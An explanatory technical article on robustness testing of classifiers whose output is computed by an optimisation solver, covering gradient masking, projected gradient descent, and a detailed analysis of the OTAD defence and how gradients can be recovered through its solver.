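# Gradient-free attacks on models whose output is computed by an optimisation solver

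## Robustness tests and models that call a solver

A gradient-free attack searches for inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong, using only the model's outputs. Most attacks on image classifiers instead compute how the model's error changes with every pixel and follow this gradient towards a mistake. Some models provide no gradient, including classifiers that answer each query by running an optimisation solver, a numerical program that finds the best point satisfying a set of constraints. Testers of such models often resort to gradient-free attacks, whose results are harder to interpret than those of an ordinary test.

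### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the altered image to be close to the original under some measure of distance and to receive a label other than the true one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a wrong label chosen in advance.

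The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the attacker may change an input. It is meaningful only with a stated norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so the attacker may shift every value by up to about 0.031. Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, compared with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.031.

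A budget and a norm are part of a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, from black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A black-box attacker may receive a score for every class or only the winning label, and may face a limit on the number of queries. The paper advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A tester with full white-box access may still choose a gradient-free attack. This is the usual situation with solver-based models, because the tester knows everything about the model but still lacks a usable gradient.

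### Robust accuracy and the failed attack

The standard score in these tests is robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines it as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the budget makes the classifier wrong. One conventional network in that study labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

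The definition covers every point in a region around each image, and nobody can check them all. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks when a norm bounds the perturbation. Testers therefore run an attack on each image and count the images that survive. A successful attack produces a specific input that anyone can feed to the model, but a failed attack shows only that one search procedure, with one set of settings, found no adversarial example. One may still exist in a part of the region that the search never visited, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can lower the measured figure.

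Suppose an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 test images, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A second attack then breaks 150 of the remaining 600, which lowers the figure to 45%. The model has not changed, and the tester could not have predicted the drop from the first result. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Two attacks that each leave 60% of images unbroken could together leave only 20% if they succeed on different images.

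More testing does not by itself solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Such rarity offers little protection against an adversary, who does not sample at random. Attack programs also vary in quality. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed testing tools can invalidate the robustness claims that rest on them, and describes a benchmark, AttackBench, that ranks attack implementations by how well they expose a model's worst case. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks on text classifiers, concludes that researchers should report a failed attack together with the search procedure used. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound instead, but usually only for models designed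 to permit one, and only for the inputs it covers.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attacker's task as a maximisation problem. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for input x moves away from the correct label y. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. PGD starts at the original image, or at a random point near it, and repeats three steps:

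1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed step size α in that direction.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means resetting any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.

In one line, with S for the set of allowed perturbations and Π for the projection,

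$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

With a budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection holds it there while the other pixels keep changing. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

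Mądry and colleagues had empirical grounds for treating PGD as a benchmark. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do significantly better. Their evidence came from ordinary neural networks, where the first of the three steps always works. That step uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through each operation in the model, from the loss to the pixels. If one operation has no available derivative, the calculation stops there and does not show the attacker how the pixels affect the loss.

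### A solver inside the model

An ordinary network layer applies an explicit formula, typically a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) proposed a layer whose output is instead the solution of an optimisation problem. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement as a composition of two functions. The first is a network that maps the input u to a set of numbers θ, which specify an optimisation problem. The second is a solver that takes θ and returns the solution s(θ). Later layers use this solution, or it serves directly as the model's output. An embedded solver is an optimisation routine that the model calls every time it processes an input.

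The best-studied case is the quadratic program, or QP. Its standard form is

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}z^{\top}Qz + q^{\top}z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b,\quad Gz \le h.$$

Here z is the list of unknowns, and the matrices Q, A and G and the vectors q, b and h are the problem data, any of which may depend on the model's input. The first expression is the objective, the quantity to minimise. Because Q is positive semidefinite, the objective's graph is a bowl, possibly with flat directions, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The equality constraints Az = b must hold exactly, and each row of the inequality constraints Gz ≤ h rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary. The solution is the lowest point of the bowl in the region that remains.

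The inequality constraints that hold with equality at the solution form the active set. The others have slack, and removing them would not change the solution of a convex problem. In the survey *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures*, Katyal (2024) states formally that each inequality is either active or has a multiplier of zero, where the multiplier measures how strongly the constraint pushes on the solution.

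A problem with one unknown, minimising ½z² − uz subject to z ≥ 0, shows how the active set affects the output. Here u comes from the input. Without the constraint, the minimum is at z = u. If u is positive, that point is allowed, so the constraint is inactive and the output equals u. If u is negative, the constraint is active and the output stays at 0. The result is the rectified linear unit, the most common nonlinear function in neural networks, and Amos and Kolter prove that a QP layer can reproduce a whole layer of such units. Larger problems behave similarly, but they have many possible active sets, and the output responds differently to the input under each.

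An attack that evaluates the model thousands of times must wait for the solver at every evaluation. Amos and Kolter timed two solvers on a batch of 128 random QPs, each with 100 variables and 100 inequality constraints. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds, and their own parallel solver took 0.18 seconds.

Designers accept this drawback because constraints can express things that ordinary layers learn badly. Amos and Kolter trained a QP layer to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from 9,000 examples without giving it the rules, and *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2026) extends this to 16×16 boards. In Wong and colleagues' speed-planning system, a network reads a traffic sign and the vehicle's state, and a QP chooses the acceleration and target speed. For robust classification, *OTAD* (Gai, Wang and Zhang, 2024) solves a quadratic problem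 for every image, with constraints intended to limit how far a small change to the image can move the output.

Gradients can be computed through an embedded solver. Amos and Kolter obtain derivatives from the KKT conditions, the equations and inequalities that characterise the solution. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) built the technique into general-purpose software in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*. But a plain call to an outside solver returns only the solution, without a derivative.

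### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are missing or useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause it. Gradients may be nonexistent or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical error, they may be random because the defence is random, or they may vanish or explode over a very long computation. A plain solver call counts as a non-differentiable operation.

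In all these cases, the attacker loses a tool for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues demonstrated this on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed to get around the masking cut the accuracy of six of the seven to 9% or less, and of the seventh to 55%. These figures exclude adversarial training, an additional defence that some of the six originally included.

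Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data. The models often gave one class the maximum possible score, and limited floating-point precision then reduced the gradient to zero.

A masked model can look like a robust one, so Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. They caution that the list may not cover every case.

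- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack has many chances to improve on its first step, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local optimum.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. The white-box attacker has all the information of the black-box attacker and more besides.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fall short of 100% success. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough, as Carlini and colleagues point out, to turn any image into a uniform grey, after which no classifier can beat guessing.
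- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues have in mind 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A method that follows useful gradients ought to beat blind luck.
- A larger budget brings no more success. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget remains allowed under a bigger one, so a flat or falling success rate points to a fault in the search. *Busting the Paper Ballot* observed such irregular behaviour on one of its networks.

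The second sign, a gradient-free attack beating a white-box one, matters most for solver-based models. In principle a white-box attacker can never do worse, since they could ignore the model's internals and run the black-box search. In practice the test compares two particular algorithms, usually PGD and some gradient-free method, and PGD is expected to win because it has more information. One backward pass gives it the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A gradient-free method has only the model's outputs, and Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries, sometimes over 100,000. If the gradient-free method wins anyway, something is wrong with the gradient. Carlini and colleagues call this strong evidence of masking and advise checking for it image by image, because an average can hide a group of images on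 which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

Researchers now routinely compare gradient-free attacks with white-box ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that Square, a gradient-free attack, was weaker against its defence than all three white-box attacks tested, and takes this as a sign that the defence does not mask its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. PGD was stronger on every model family except Laplace RFC, and the paper concludes that only this family masks its gradients.

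SPSA used 16 random samples per gradient estimate for most of the models, so its estimates are rough for an image with hundreds of pixels. If it still beats PGD, the case for masking is strong. If it loses, the gradients may be sound, or SPSA may have been too weak to reveal the problem. Carlini and colleagues report that randomised models defeat most gradient-free attacks, and that a model which rounds or thresholds its scores can defeat the attacks that need scores.

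When a model makes a plain solver call, gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can't be compared, because PGD cannot run unless the tester supplies an approximate gradient for the solver. If PGD then does poorly, the approximation may be the cause. Gai and colleagues could not differentiate OTAD's output directly, so they used gradient-free attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), which presents a widely used public ranking of robust models, instead excludes any model with an optimisation loop in its forward pass, on the grounds that such designs can make standard attacks fail without truly improving robustness. It also observes that gradient-free attacks do not perform as well as gradient-based ones.

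Excluding these models from a ranking keeps unreliable figures out of it but leaves the models unassessed. Some of them may be robust, since a solver can impose constraints that limit the effect of a perturbation. But the solver also blocks gradient-based attacks, which testers trust most, and leaves them with weaker gradient-free attacks. When a weaker attack fails, the failure is weaker evidence that the model is robust. It is therefore unclear what a tester can conclude when a solver blocks the standard attack.

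## A classifier that solves a quadratic problem for every input

OTAD (Optimal Transport induced Adversarial Defense) combines a trained network with an embedded solver. Gai and colleagues first train the network and record the feature vector it assigns to each training image, then stop using most of the network. To classify a new image, OTAD finds the most similar training images, and a solver computes a feature for the new image from theirs. The network's last layer turns this feature into a label. An attacker can therefore change the label only by changing the solver's output, which the equations restrict considerably.

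### Training

The network is a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If $x^{k-1}$ enters block k, then $x^{k-1} + R_k(x^{k-1})$ leaves it. After m blocks, the training image x_i has become the feature z_i, and a linear classifier H converts z_i into one score per class. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\left(H(z_i),\,y_i\right) + \alpha\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left\|R_k(x_i^{k-1})\right\|^2 .$$

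The first sum is the ordinary classification loss, where y_i is the correct label. The second, weighted by α, is an energy penalty equal to the total squared length of the corrections. The penalty favours networks that classify the training images correctly while moving each one as little as possible on the way to its feature.

Optimal transport theory studies how to move one distribution of points onto another at the least total cost. By Brenier's theorem, when the cost is squared distance, the optimal map is the gradient of a convex function. If that function also has limited curvature, its gradient changes slowly, so nearby images receive nearby features. A gradient has one component per input variable, so the features must have the same dimension as the images. For MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Gai and colleagues used five fully connected blocks, all 784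 wide. They also applied weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, because they had found that it pushes the network towards an optimal transport map.

The trained network labels 98.26% of MNIST test images correctly, but small perturbations can still fool it. It matches a well-behaved transport map only at the training points. OTAD therefore keeps the pairs (x_i, z_i) and the classifier H, but replaces the network that mapped x_i to z_i with an optimisation problem.

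### From a new image to a label

To classify an image x′, OTAD first finds the K training points nearest to x′ in ℓ2 distance, called the neighbour set N_K(x′). It ignores all other training points because a distant one may lie across a discontinuity in the optimal transport map. The map may be discontinuous if the target region is not convex, for instance because the features of different classes form separate clusters.

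OTAD then looks for a convex function h whose gradient at each neighbour x_i equals the feature z_i. The function must be L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points, and l-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least l in every direction. Finding such a function from a list of points and gradients is called the convex integration problem. *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur, 2015) provides the theory, which it uses to calculate how badly an optimisation algorithm can perform. Its theorem implies that a suitable h exists exactly when there are numbers u_i, the values of h at the neighbours, that satisfy the following inequality for every pair of neighbours i and j. The equation numbers are those of the OTAD paper, which arranges the terms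 differently.

$$u_i - \left(u_j + \langle z_j,\,x_i-x_j\rangle\right) \ge \frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2 + lL\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2 - 2l\,\langle z_i-z_j,\,x_i-x_j\rangle}{2(L-l)} \tag{15}$$

Angle brackets denote the inner product of two vectors, and double bars denote Euclidean length. For l = 0, the value Gai and colleagues used, the right side simplifies to ‖z_i − z_j‖²/2L. The bracket on the left is the height, at x_i, of the tangent plane to h at x_j. Every convex function lies on or above its tangent planes. The right side requires a gap between them, because a function with limited curvature cannot change its gradient from z_j to z_i without rising above the plane.

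Taylor and colleagues show with a small example why the gap is necessary. Suppose a function of one variable has value 1 and slope −2 at x = −1, and value 0 and slope −1 at x = 0. These data violate inequality (15) with L = 1, even though neither point lies below the other's tangent and the slopes differ by no more than the distance between the points. No smooth convex function fits them. The tangent at 0 passes exactly through the point at −1, so a convex function would have to follow that line between the two points and have a sharp corner at −1, which a smooth function cannot have.

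The x's and z's are already known, so (15) is linear in the unknown u_i. With K = 10 neighbours, there are 10 unknowns and 90 inequalities. Gai and colleagues solve this problem with MOSEK, a commercial optimisation package.

Sometimes no suitable u_i exist. The algorithm then raises L and lowers l by fixed steps, writing the relaxed values as L_t and l_t, and tries again. On MNIST the starting values are L = 2 and l = 0 and both steps are 0.2, so the second attempt uses L_t = 2.2 and l_t = −0.2. A negative l_t allows h to curve downwards, so h need no longer be convex, and it also falls outside the range that Taylor and colleagues' theorem covers. Raising L alone would not always work, however. Adding (15) for the pair (i, j) to (15) for the pair (j, i), with l = 0, eliminates the unknown values and leaves

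$$\langle z_i - z_j,\; x_i - x_j\rangle \ge \frac{1}{L}\|z_i-z_j\|^2 .$$

If the difference between two neighbours' features points against the difference between their images, the left side is negative and no value of L satisfies the inequality. The energy penalty should make such conflicts rarer, since the pairs in an exact optimal transport map never produce them. In the revised paper, OTAD also keeps L within a tolerance by finding the neighbour responsible for a violated inequality and deleting or replacing it.

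With the u_i in hand, MOSEK solves a second problem for the feature z′ of the new image:

$$\min_{v,\,z'}\; v \quad\text{subject to, for every neighbour } i,$$

$$v - \left(u_i + \langle z_i,\,x'-x_i\rangle\right) \ge \frac{\|z'-z_i\|^2 + lL\,\|x'-x_i\|^2 - 2l\,\langle z'-z_i,\,x'-x_i\rangle}{2(L-l)}. \tag{16}$$

The unknowns are a number v for the value of h at x′ and a vector z′ for its gradient there. Each constraint is inequality (15) with the new point in place of one of the neighbours. Because z′ appears squared in the constraints, the problem is a quadratically constrained program (QCP), not an ordinary QP. Minimising v selects the lowest value that a function fitting all the neighbours could take at x′. OTAD then computes H(z′) and returns the class with the highest score. On unaltered MNIST images this procedure is 96.3% accurate, about two percentage points below the network it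 replaces.

An earlier paper, *Regularity as Regularization* (Paty, d'Aspremont and Cuturi, 2019), uses the same two sets of inequalities to estimate transport maps. It treats the gradients z_i as unknowns and fits them to a target distribution, whereas OTAD takes them from a trained network. It also divides the space into regions once, in advance. OTAD assembles a new neighbour set for every input, and this difference affects its robustness.

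### What a bound on L is for

The defence is meant to work by limiting how far a perturbation of the image can move the feature z′. Let m be the distance from z′ to the nearest point at which H would choose another class. If the feature moves by at most L times the length of the perturbation, no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label, whatever attack produced it. With L = 2 and m = 3, for example, the image is safe from every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 1.5.

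A smaller L widens the safe region but makes it harder to fit one function to all the neighbours. If two neighbours are 1 apart and their features are 3 apart, no function with L = 2 can fit both. Gai and colleagues measured this trade-off on MNIST. The original network had a local Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of feature change to input change near a point) of about 5.6. OTAD's own constant rose with the difference L − l. Standard accuracy was lower when OTAD's constant was either small or large. When it was small, the features departed from those that correctly separate the classes. Results were best with L − l slightly below the original network's constant, although the main MNIST comparison uses a difference of 2.

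### The solver's answer as a weighted average

The QCP has a simpler form that shows what its answer can look like. The following derivation uses only inequality (16) and the KKT conditions, and it begins with l = 0. Each constraint is then

$$v \ge c_i + \frac{1}{2L}\|z'-z_i\|^2, \qquad c_i = u_i + \langle z_i,\,x'-x_i\rangle .$$

As a function of z′, the right side is a bowl whose lowest point is at z_i, where its height is c_i. All K bowls have the same curvature, 1/L. The solver searches for the z′ at which the highest of the K bowls is as low as possible.

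Let λ_i ≥ 0 be the multiplier of neighbour i's constraint. At the solution, no small change in v or z′ can improve the objective without breaking a constraint. For v, this gives Σλ_i = 1. For z′, it gives Σλ_i(z′ − z_i) = 0, and together the two equations yield

$$z' = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i z_i, \qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i = 1 .$$

The feature of the new image is therefore a weighted average of its neighbours' features. Only neighbours whose constraints are in the active set can have a positive weight.

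Substituting this expression back into the problem leaves an ordinary QP whose only unknowns are the K weights:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \frac{1}{2L}\left\|\sum_i\lambda_i z_i\right\|^2 - \sum_i \lambda_i\left(c_i + \frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2L}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1 .$$

This QP gives the same z′ as the QCP, but for MNIST it has 10 unknowns instead of 785. As long as the neighbour set and the u_i stay the same, the input image x′ enters only through the c_i, which are linear in x′, and the feature is a piecewise linear function of x′.

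The reduction also works for other values of l, because all the constraints still share one curvature, but the answer then has an additional term:

$$z' = \sum_i\lambda_i z_i + l\left(x' - \sum_i\lambda_i x_i\right).$$

It is a pure average of the neighbours' features only when l = 0. This also depends on choosing the lowest function that fits the data. *The exact information-based complexity of smooth convex minimization* (Drori, 2016) constructs another smooth convex function that fits the same kind of data, again by optimising over weights that sum to 1. Without the optional extra freedom that Drori allows, its gradient is Σα_i g_i + L(x′ − Σα_i x_i), where the g_i are the given gradients and the α_i are the weights. A version of OTAD built on that function would satisfy the same bound L, but its outputs would not be averages.

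For example, suppose the QCP has one input variable and two neighbours, a training point at 0 with feature 0 and another at 1 with feature 1. With L = 2 and l = 0, inequality (15) requires u_2 − u_1 to lie between 0.25 and 0.75. If the solver picks 0.5, the feature of a new point x′ stays at 0 until x′ reaches 0.25, climbs with slope 2 until x′ = 0.75, and stays at 1 after that. The feature changes only while both neighbours have nonzero weight, and its slope there is the maximum that L allows.

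The example also shows that the feature can depend on the solver's choice among valid answers. If the solver picks 0.25 for u_2 − u_1, the climb runs from 0.5 to 1, and if it picks 0.75, the climb runs from 0 to 0.5. The feature at x′ = 0.5 is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which of three equally valid answers the solver returns for the first problem. OTAD's algorithm requires only feasible values and has no rule for choosing among them. When neighbours from different classes are present, the label can therefore depend on which solver runs and how it breaks the tie.

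### When a perturbation can change the label

H is linear, so its scores for a weighted average of features are the weighted averages of its scores for those features. If H assigns every neighbour's feature to class c, then c also scores highest for any weighted average of them, and OTAD must return c, whatever weights the solver finds and whatever the value of L. A perturbed image with the same neighbours therefore gets the same label. An attacker can succeed only by starting from an image whose neighbours H already assigns to different classes, or by changing the neighbour set to include at least one feature that H assigns to another class.

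The result needs several conditions, which the published algorithm meets with some ambiguity.

- The QCP must use l = 0. As Gai and colleagues print the algorithm, the relaxed constants L_t and l_t apply only to the search for the u_i, and the QCP returns to the original L and l. The text beside it, however, speaks of repeating the whole procedure with a smaller l and a larger L. A larger L does no harm to the average. With l = −0.2, the additional term could carry the feature into another class even when all the neighbours agree.
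- The neighbours that must agree are the ones in the final QCP. The printed algorithm always uses the K nearest. Deleting a troublesome neighbour, as the revised text permits, leaves a unanimous set unanimous, but a substitute could come from another class.
- Agreement refers to the classes that H assigns to the stored features, not to the training labels. The two coincide where the network has fitted the training data.
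- The solver must be accurate. A real solver stops within a tolerance, so z′ is very close to the average without equalling it exactly. This could matter only if the scores of two classes were almost tied.

When these conditions hold and OTAD uses the K nearest neighbours without substitution, a tester can calculate a safe distance without running the solver. Let d_K be the distance from the image to its K-th nearest training point, and let d* be the distance to the nearest training point whose feature H assigns to a different class from the neighbours' class. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r changes the distance to any training point by at most r. No point from a different class can therefore become one of the K nearest while d_K + r < d* − r, so a perturbation shorter than (d* − d_K)/2 cannot change the label. For example, if d_K is 5 and d* is 8, the safe distance is 1.5.

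The safe distance does not contain L, and its derivation does not use optimal transport. A much simpler classifier that weighted all K neighbours equally would have the same guarantee. The QCP affects the label only where the neighbours disagree, so where they agree, the protection comes from the nearest-neighbour search.

Gai and colleagues describe OTAD as a weighted nearest-neighbour method and compare it with the equal-weight version on unaltered images. At K = 10 on MNIST, OTAD scores 96.3% and equal weighting 95.0%. On CIFAR-10, with plain ℓ2 distance for finding neighbours, the Transformer version of OTAD scores 41.7% and equal weighting 35.1%. The solver's weights therefore help more on the harder data. But the network that supplied the CIFAR-10 features is 90.29% accurate on its own, so a poor choice of neighbours loses far more accuracy than good weighting recovers.

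The neighbours can also all agree on the wrong class, and then no choice of weights can correct the error. Gai and colleagues test the dependence on neighbours with artificial data, drawing 128-dimensional points from one bell-shaped distribution per class and gradually increasing the spread. At a spread of 0.2, the network is 100% accurate and OTAD is 99.44% accurate. At 0.3, the network still reaches 99.00%, but OTAD falls to 78.69%. They attribute the loss to neighbourhoods that contain misleading points, where H may assign the features to several classes and the agreement argument then offers no protection.

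The agreement argument works for any stored features, so a network without residual connections can also supply them. When Gai and colleagues tried this, the classifier was 97.2% accurate on unaltered MNIST images, compared with 96.3% for the residual version. The transport theory may still help by producing features that satisfy (15) without relaxation and change gradually near the boundaries between classes.

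### Jumps between neighbour sets

The bound L does hold as long as the neighbour set stays the same. Take two inputs a and b with the same neighbours and the same u_i, and let z_a and z_b be their features. The optimality condition of the QP for a says that moving from its own weights towards those of b cannot improve the objective, and the condition for b says the reverse. Adding the two gives

$$\|z_a - z_b\|^2 \le L\,\langle z_a-z_b,\; a-b\rangle ,$$

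and therefore ‖z_a − z_b‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖. The proof never uses inequality (15), so the bound survives even when OTAD had to relax the constants to find the u_i. What may fail after relaxation is the fit, since the QCP need no longer return z_i when the input is the training point x_i. Drori's theorem has the same structure: the smoothness of the interpolating function holds for any data, and only the fit requires an inequality like (15).

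When the perturbation changes the neighbour set, the solver receives a different problem, and its answer can be far from the previous one. With K = 1, for example, the weighted average is the feature of the nearest training point. It is constant around each training point, so the bound holds there, but it jumps where two training points tie for nearest. An arbitrarily small perturbation across that boundary can move the feature by the full distance between the two stored features, and the label changes if the two points belong to different classes.

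With K = 10, the feature can jump when the set of neighbours changes, and OTAD has no step that makes it continuous across the boundary. The feature stays the same if the neighbour that leaves had zero weight, the one that replaces it also gets zero weight, and the differences between the other neighbours' u_i do not change. However, the new set brings new inequalities, which may shift the u_i even for the nine neighbours that remain.

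Paty and colleagues state the corresponding limit for their own method, whose smoothness condition applies only to pairs of points in the same region. In one of their test cases, the map cuts a ball in half and moves the halves apart. It preserves distances within each half, so its Lipschitz constant there is 1, but it is discontinuous across the cut. In OTAD, each set of K nearest training points that occurs for some input defines such a region, and the boundaries lie where the K-th and (K+1)-th nearest training points are equally far from the input.

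The local Lipschitz property therefore guarantees less than a reader might expect. A bound that holds close to an image does not limit how much the output changes under a larger perturbation that crosses a boundary, and the image may itself lie very close to a boundary. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that some discontinuity is unavoidable, because a classifier must change its answer somewhere between two touching classes. The guarantee would still be useful if the output jumped only there, but it can also jump wherever one training point replaces another in the neighbour set.

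The Lipschitz constants that Gai and colleagues measured do not distinguish a jump from a steep slope, because they were computed at a noise level of about 0.3. At that scale, a jump of length 1 looks the same as a steady slope of about 3.3. To tell them apart, a tester would have to compare points on either side of a boundary at ever smaller distances and check whether the ratio of output change to input distance keeps growing.

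### The Transformer versions

OTAD-T applies the method to a vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. The optimisation problem relates these initial vectors to the network's final features, so L limits changes relative to the patch vectors, not directly to the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 patches with 384 numbers each. The main experiments keep K = 10, L = 2 and l = 0, with relaxation steps of 1. To find better neighbours, Gai and colleagues train a second network, the DML-net, to place images of the same class close together, and search by distance in its output. OTAD-T-NN replaces the solver with CIP-net, a network trained to imitate the solver's answers, which makes the model faster and differentiable.

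The learned distance has a large effect on accuracy. With a small residual network as the DML-net, OTAD-T labels 91.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than the original Transformer. However, the safe distance of (d* − d_K)/2 now applies to changes in the DML-net's output rather than in the image, and a small change in the pixels may move that output a long way. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that a DML-net that is not robust gives better neighbours but makes the model more vulnerable.

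The agreement argument also holds for OTAD-T if the neighbour set is unchanged and every operation after the solver is linear. Vision Transformers commonly rescale their features just before the last layer, so an implementation has to apply the solver after that step. Even then, OTAD-T-NN has no such guarantee, because CIP-net only approximates the solver and its design does not force its output to be a weighted average of the neighbours' features.

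## Why the gradient stops at the solver, and how it can be recovered

Gai and colleagues attacked OTAD without gradients because they could not differentiate its output directly. This difficulty can have three causes. The solver may be an outside program that returns its solution without a derivative. The solution may be flat as a function of the input, so that the correct derivative is zero, or it may have kinks where no single derivative exists. Discrete steps around the solver, such as OTAD's search for the nearest training points, may also make the output jump. A tester can fix the software to supply a missing derivative, but this does not remove flat regions or jumps, which are properties of the model.

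*Implicit Bilevel Optimization* (Alesiani, 2023) similarly distinguishes between a gradient that is zero almost everywhere because the unknowns of the optimisation problem are discrete, and one that may merely be inaccessible because the solver is a complex black box. An inaccessible gradient can still be useful to an attacker who finds a way to compute it.

### The break in the chain rule

Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch record each operation as a model runs, and backpropagation goes through this record in reverse. The record stops when OTAD passes its optimisation problem to the solver MOSEK, which returns the feature z′ as plain numbers. The function from image to feature may still have a derivative at the given image.

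One remedy, which Amos and Kolter call unrolling, is to program the solver inside the library so that the record covers every iteration. They note that this enlarges the network considerably, and that solvers for constrained problems often contain projection steps that are hard to unroll. Agrawal and colleagues add that unrolling has to be redone for each algorithm and gives only an approximate derivative. It also requires the solver's source code, which vendors of commercial packages do not normally provide. The alternative is to differentiate the conditions that any correct answer satisfies, regardless of how the solver reached it.

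### Differentiating the KKT conditions

Take the standard QP: minimise ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h. Let ν hold the multipliers of the equality constraints and λ those of the inequalities. The KKT conditions are

$$Qz + q + A^{\top}\nu + G^{\top}\lambda = 0,\qquad Az = b,\qquad Gz \le h,\qquad \lambda \ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i\,(Gz-h)_i = 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

In the first equation, the gradient of the objective balances the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers. The last condition forces the multiplier of every inactive constraint to zero.

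Now let the input change slightly, so that the problem data change by dQ, dq and so on. As long as the active set J stays the same, the inactive inequalities have no effect and the active ones behave like equalities. Only equations are left, and they must still hold after the change. Differentiating them gives a linear system for the change in the solution:

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & A^{\top} & G_J^{\top}\\ A & 0 & 0\\ G_J & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} dz\\ d\nu\\ d\lambda_J\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -dQ\,z - dq - dA^{\top}\nu - dG_J^{\top}\lambda_J\\ db - dA\,z\\ dh_J - dG_J\,z\end{bmatrix}.$$

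G_J and h_J contain only the rows of the active constraints. Once the solver has finished, the matrix and the solution z are known. Backpropagation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to z and solves one system with the same symmetric matrix to get the gradient with respect to all the problem data. Ordinary backpropagation then continues to the pixels, so an attacker does not need a separate calculation for each one.

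The rectified linear unit provides a check, since it is the solution to minimising ½z² − uz subject to z ≥ 0. If u is positive, no constraint is active and the system gives dz = du, a slope of 1. If u is negative, the constraint is active and its row in the system gives dz = 0. At u = 0 the constraint holds with equality, but its multiplier, which equals −u for negative u, is zero. The slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the derivative does not exist there.

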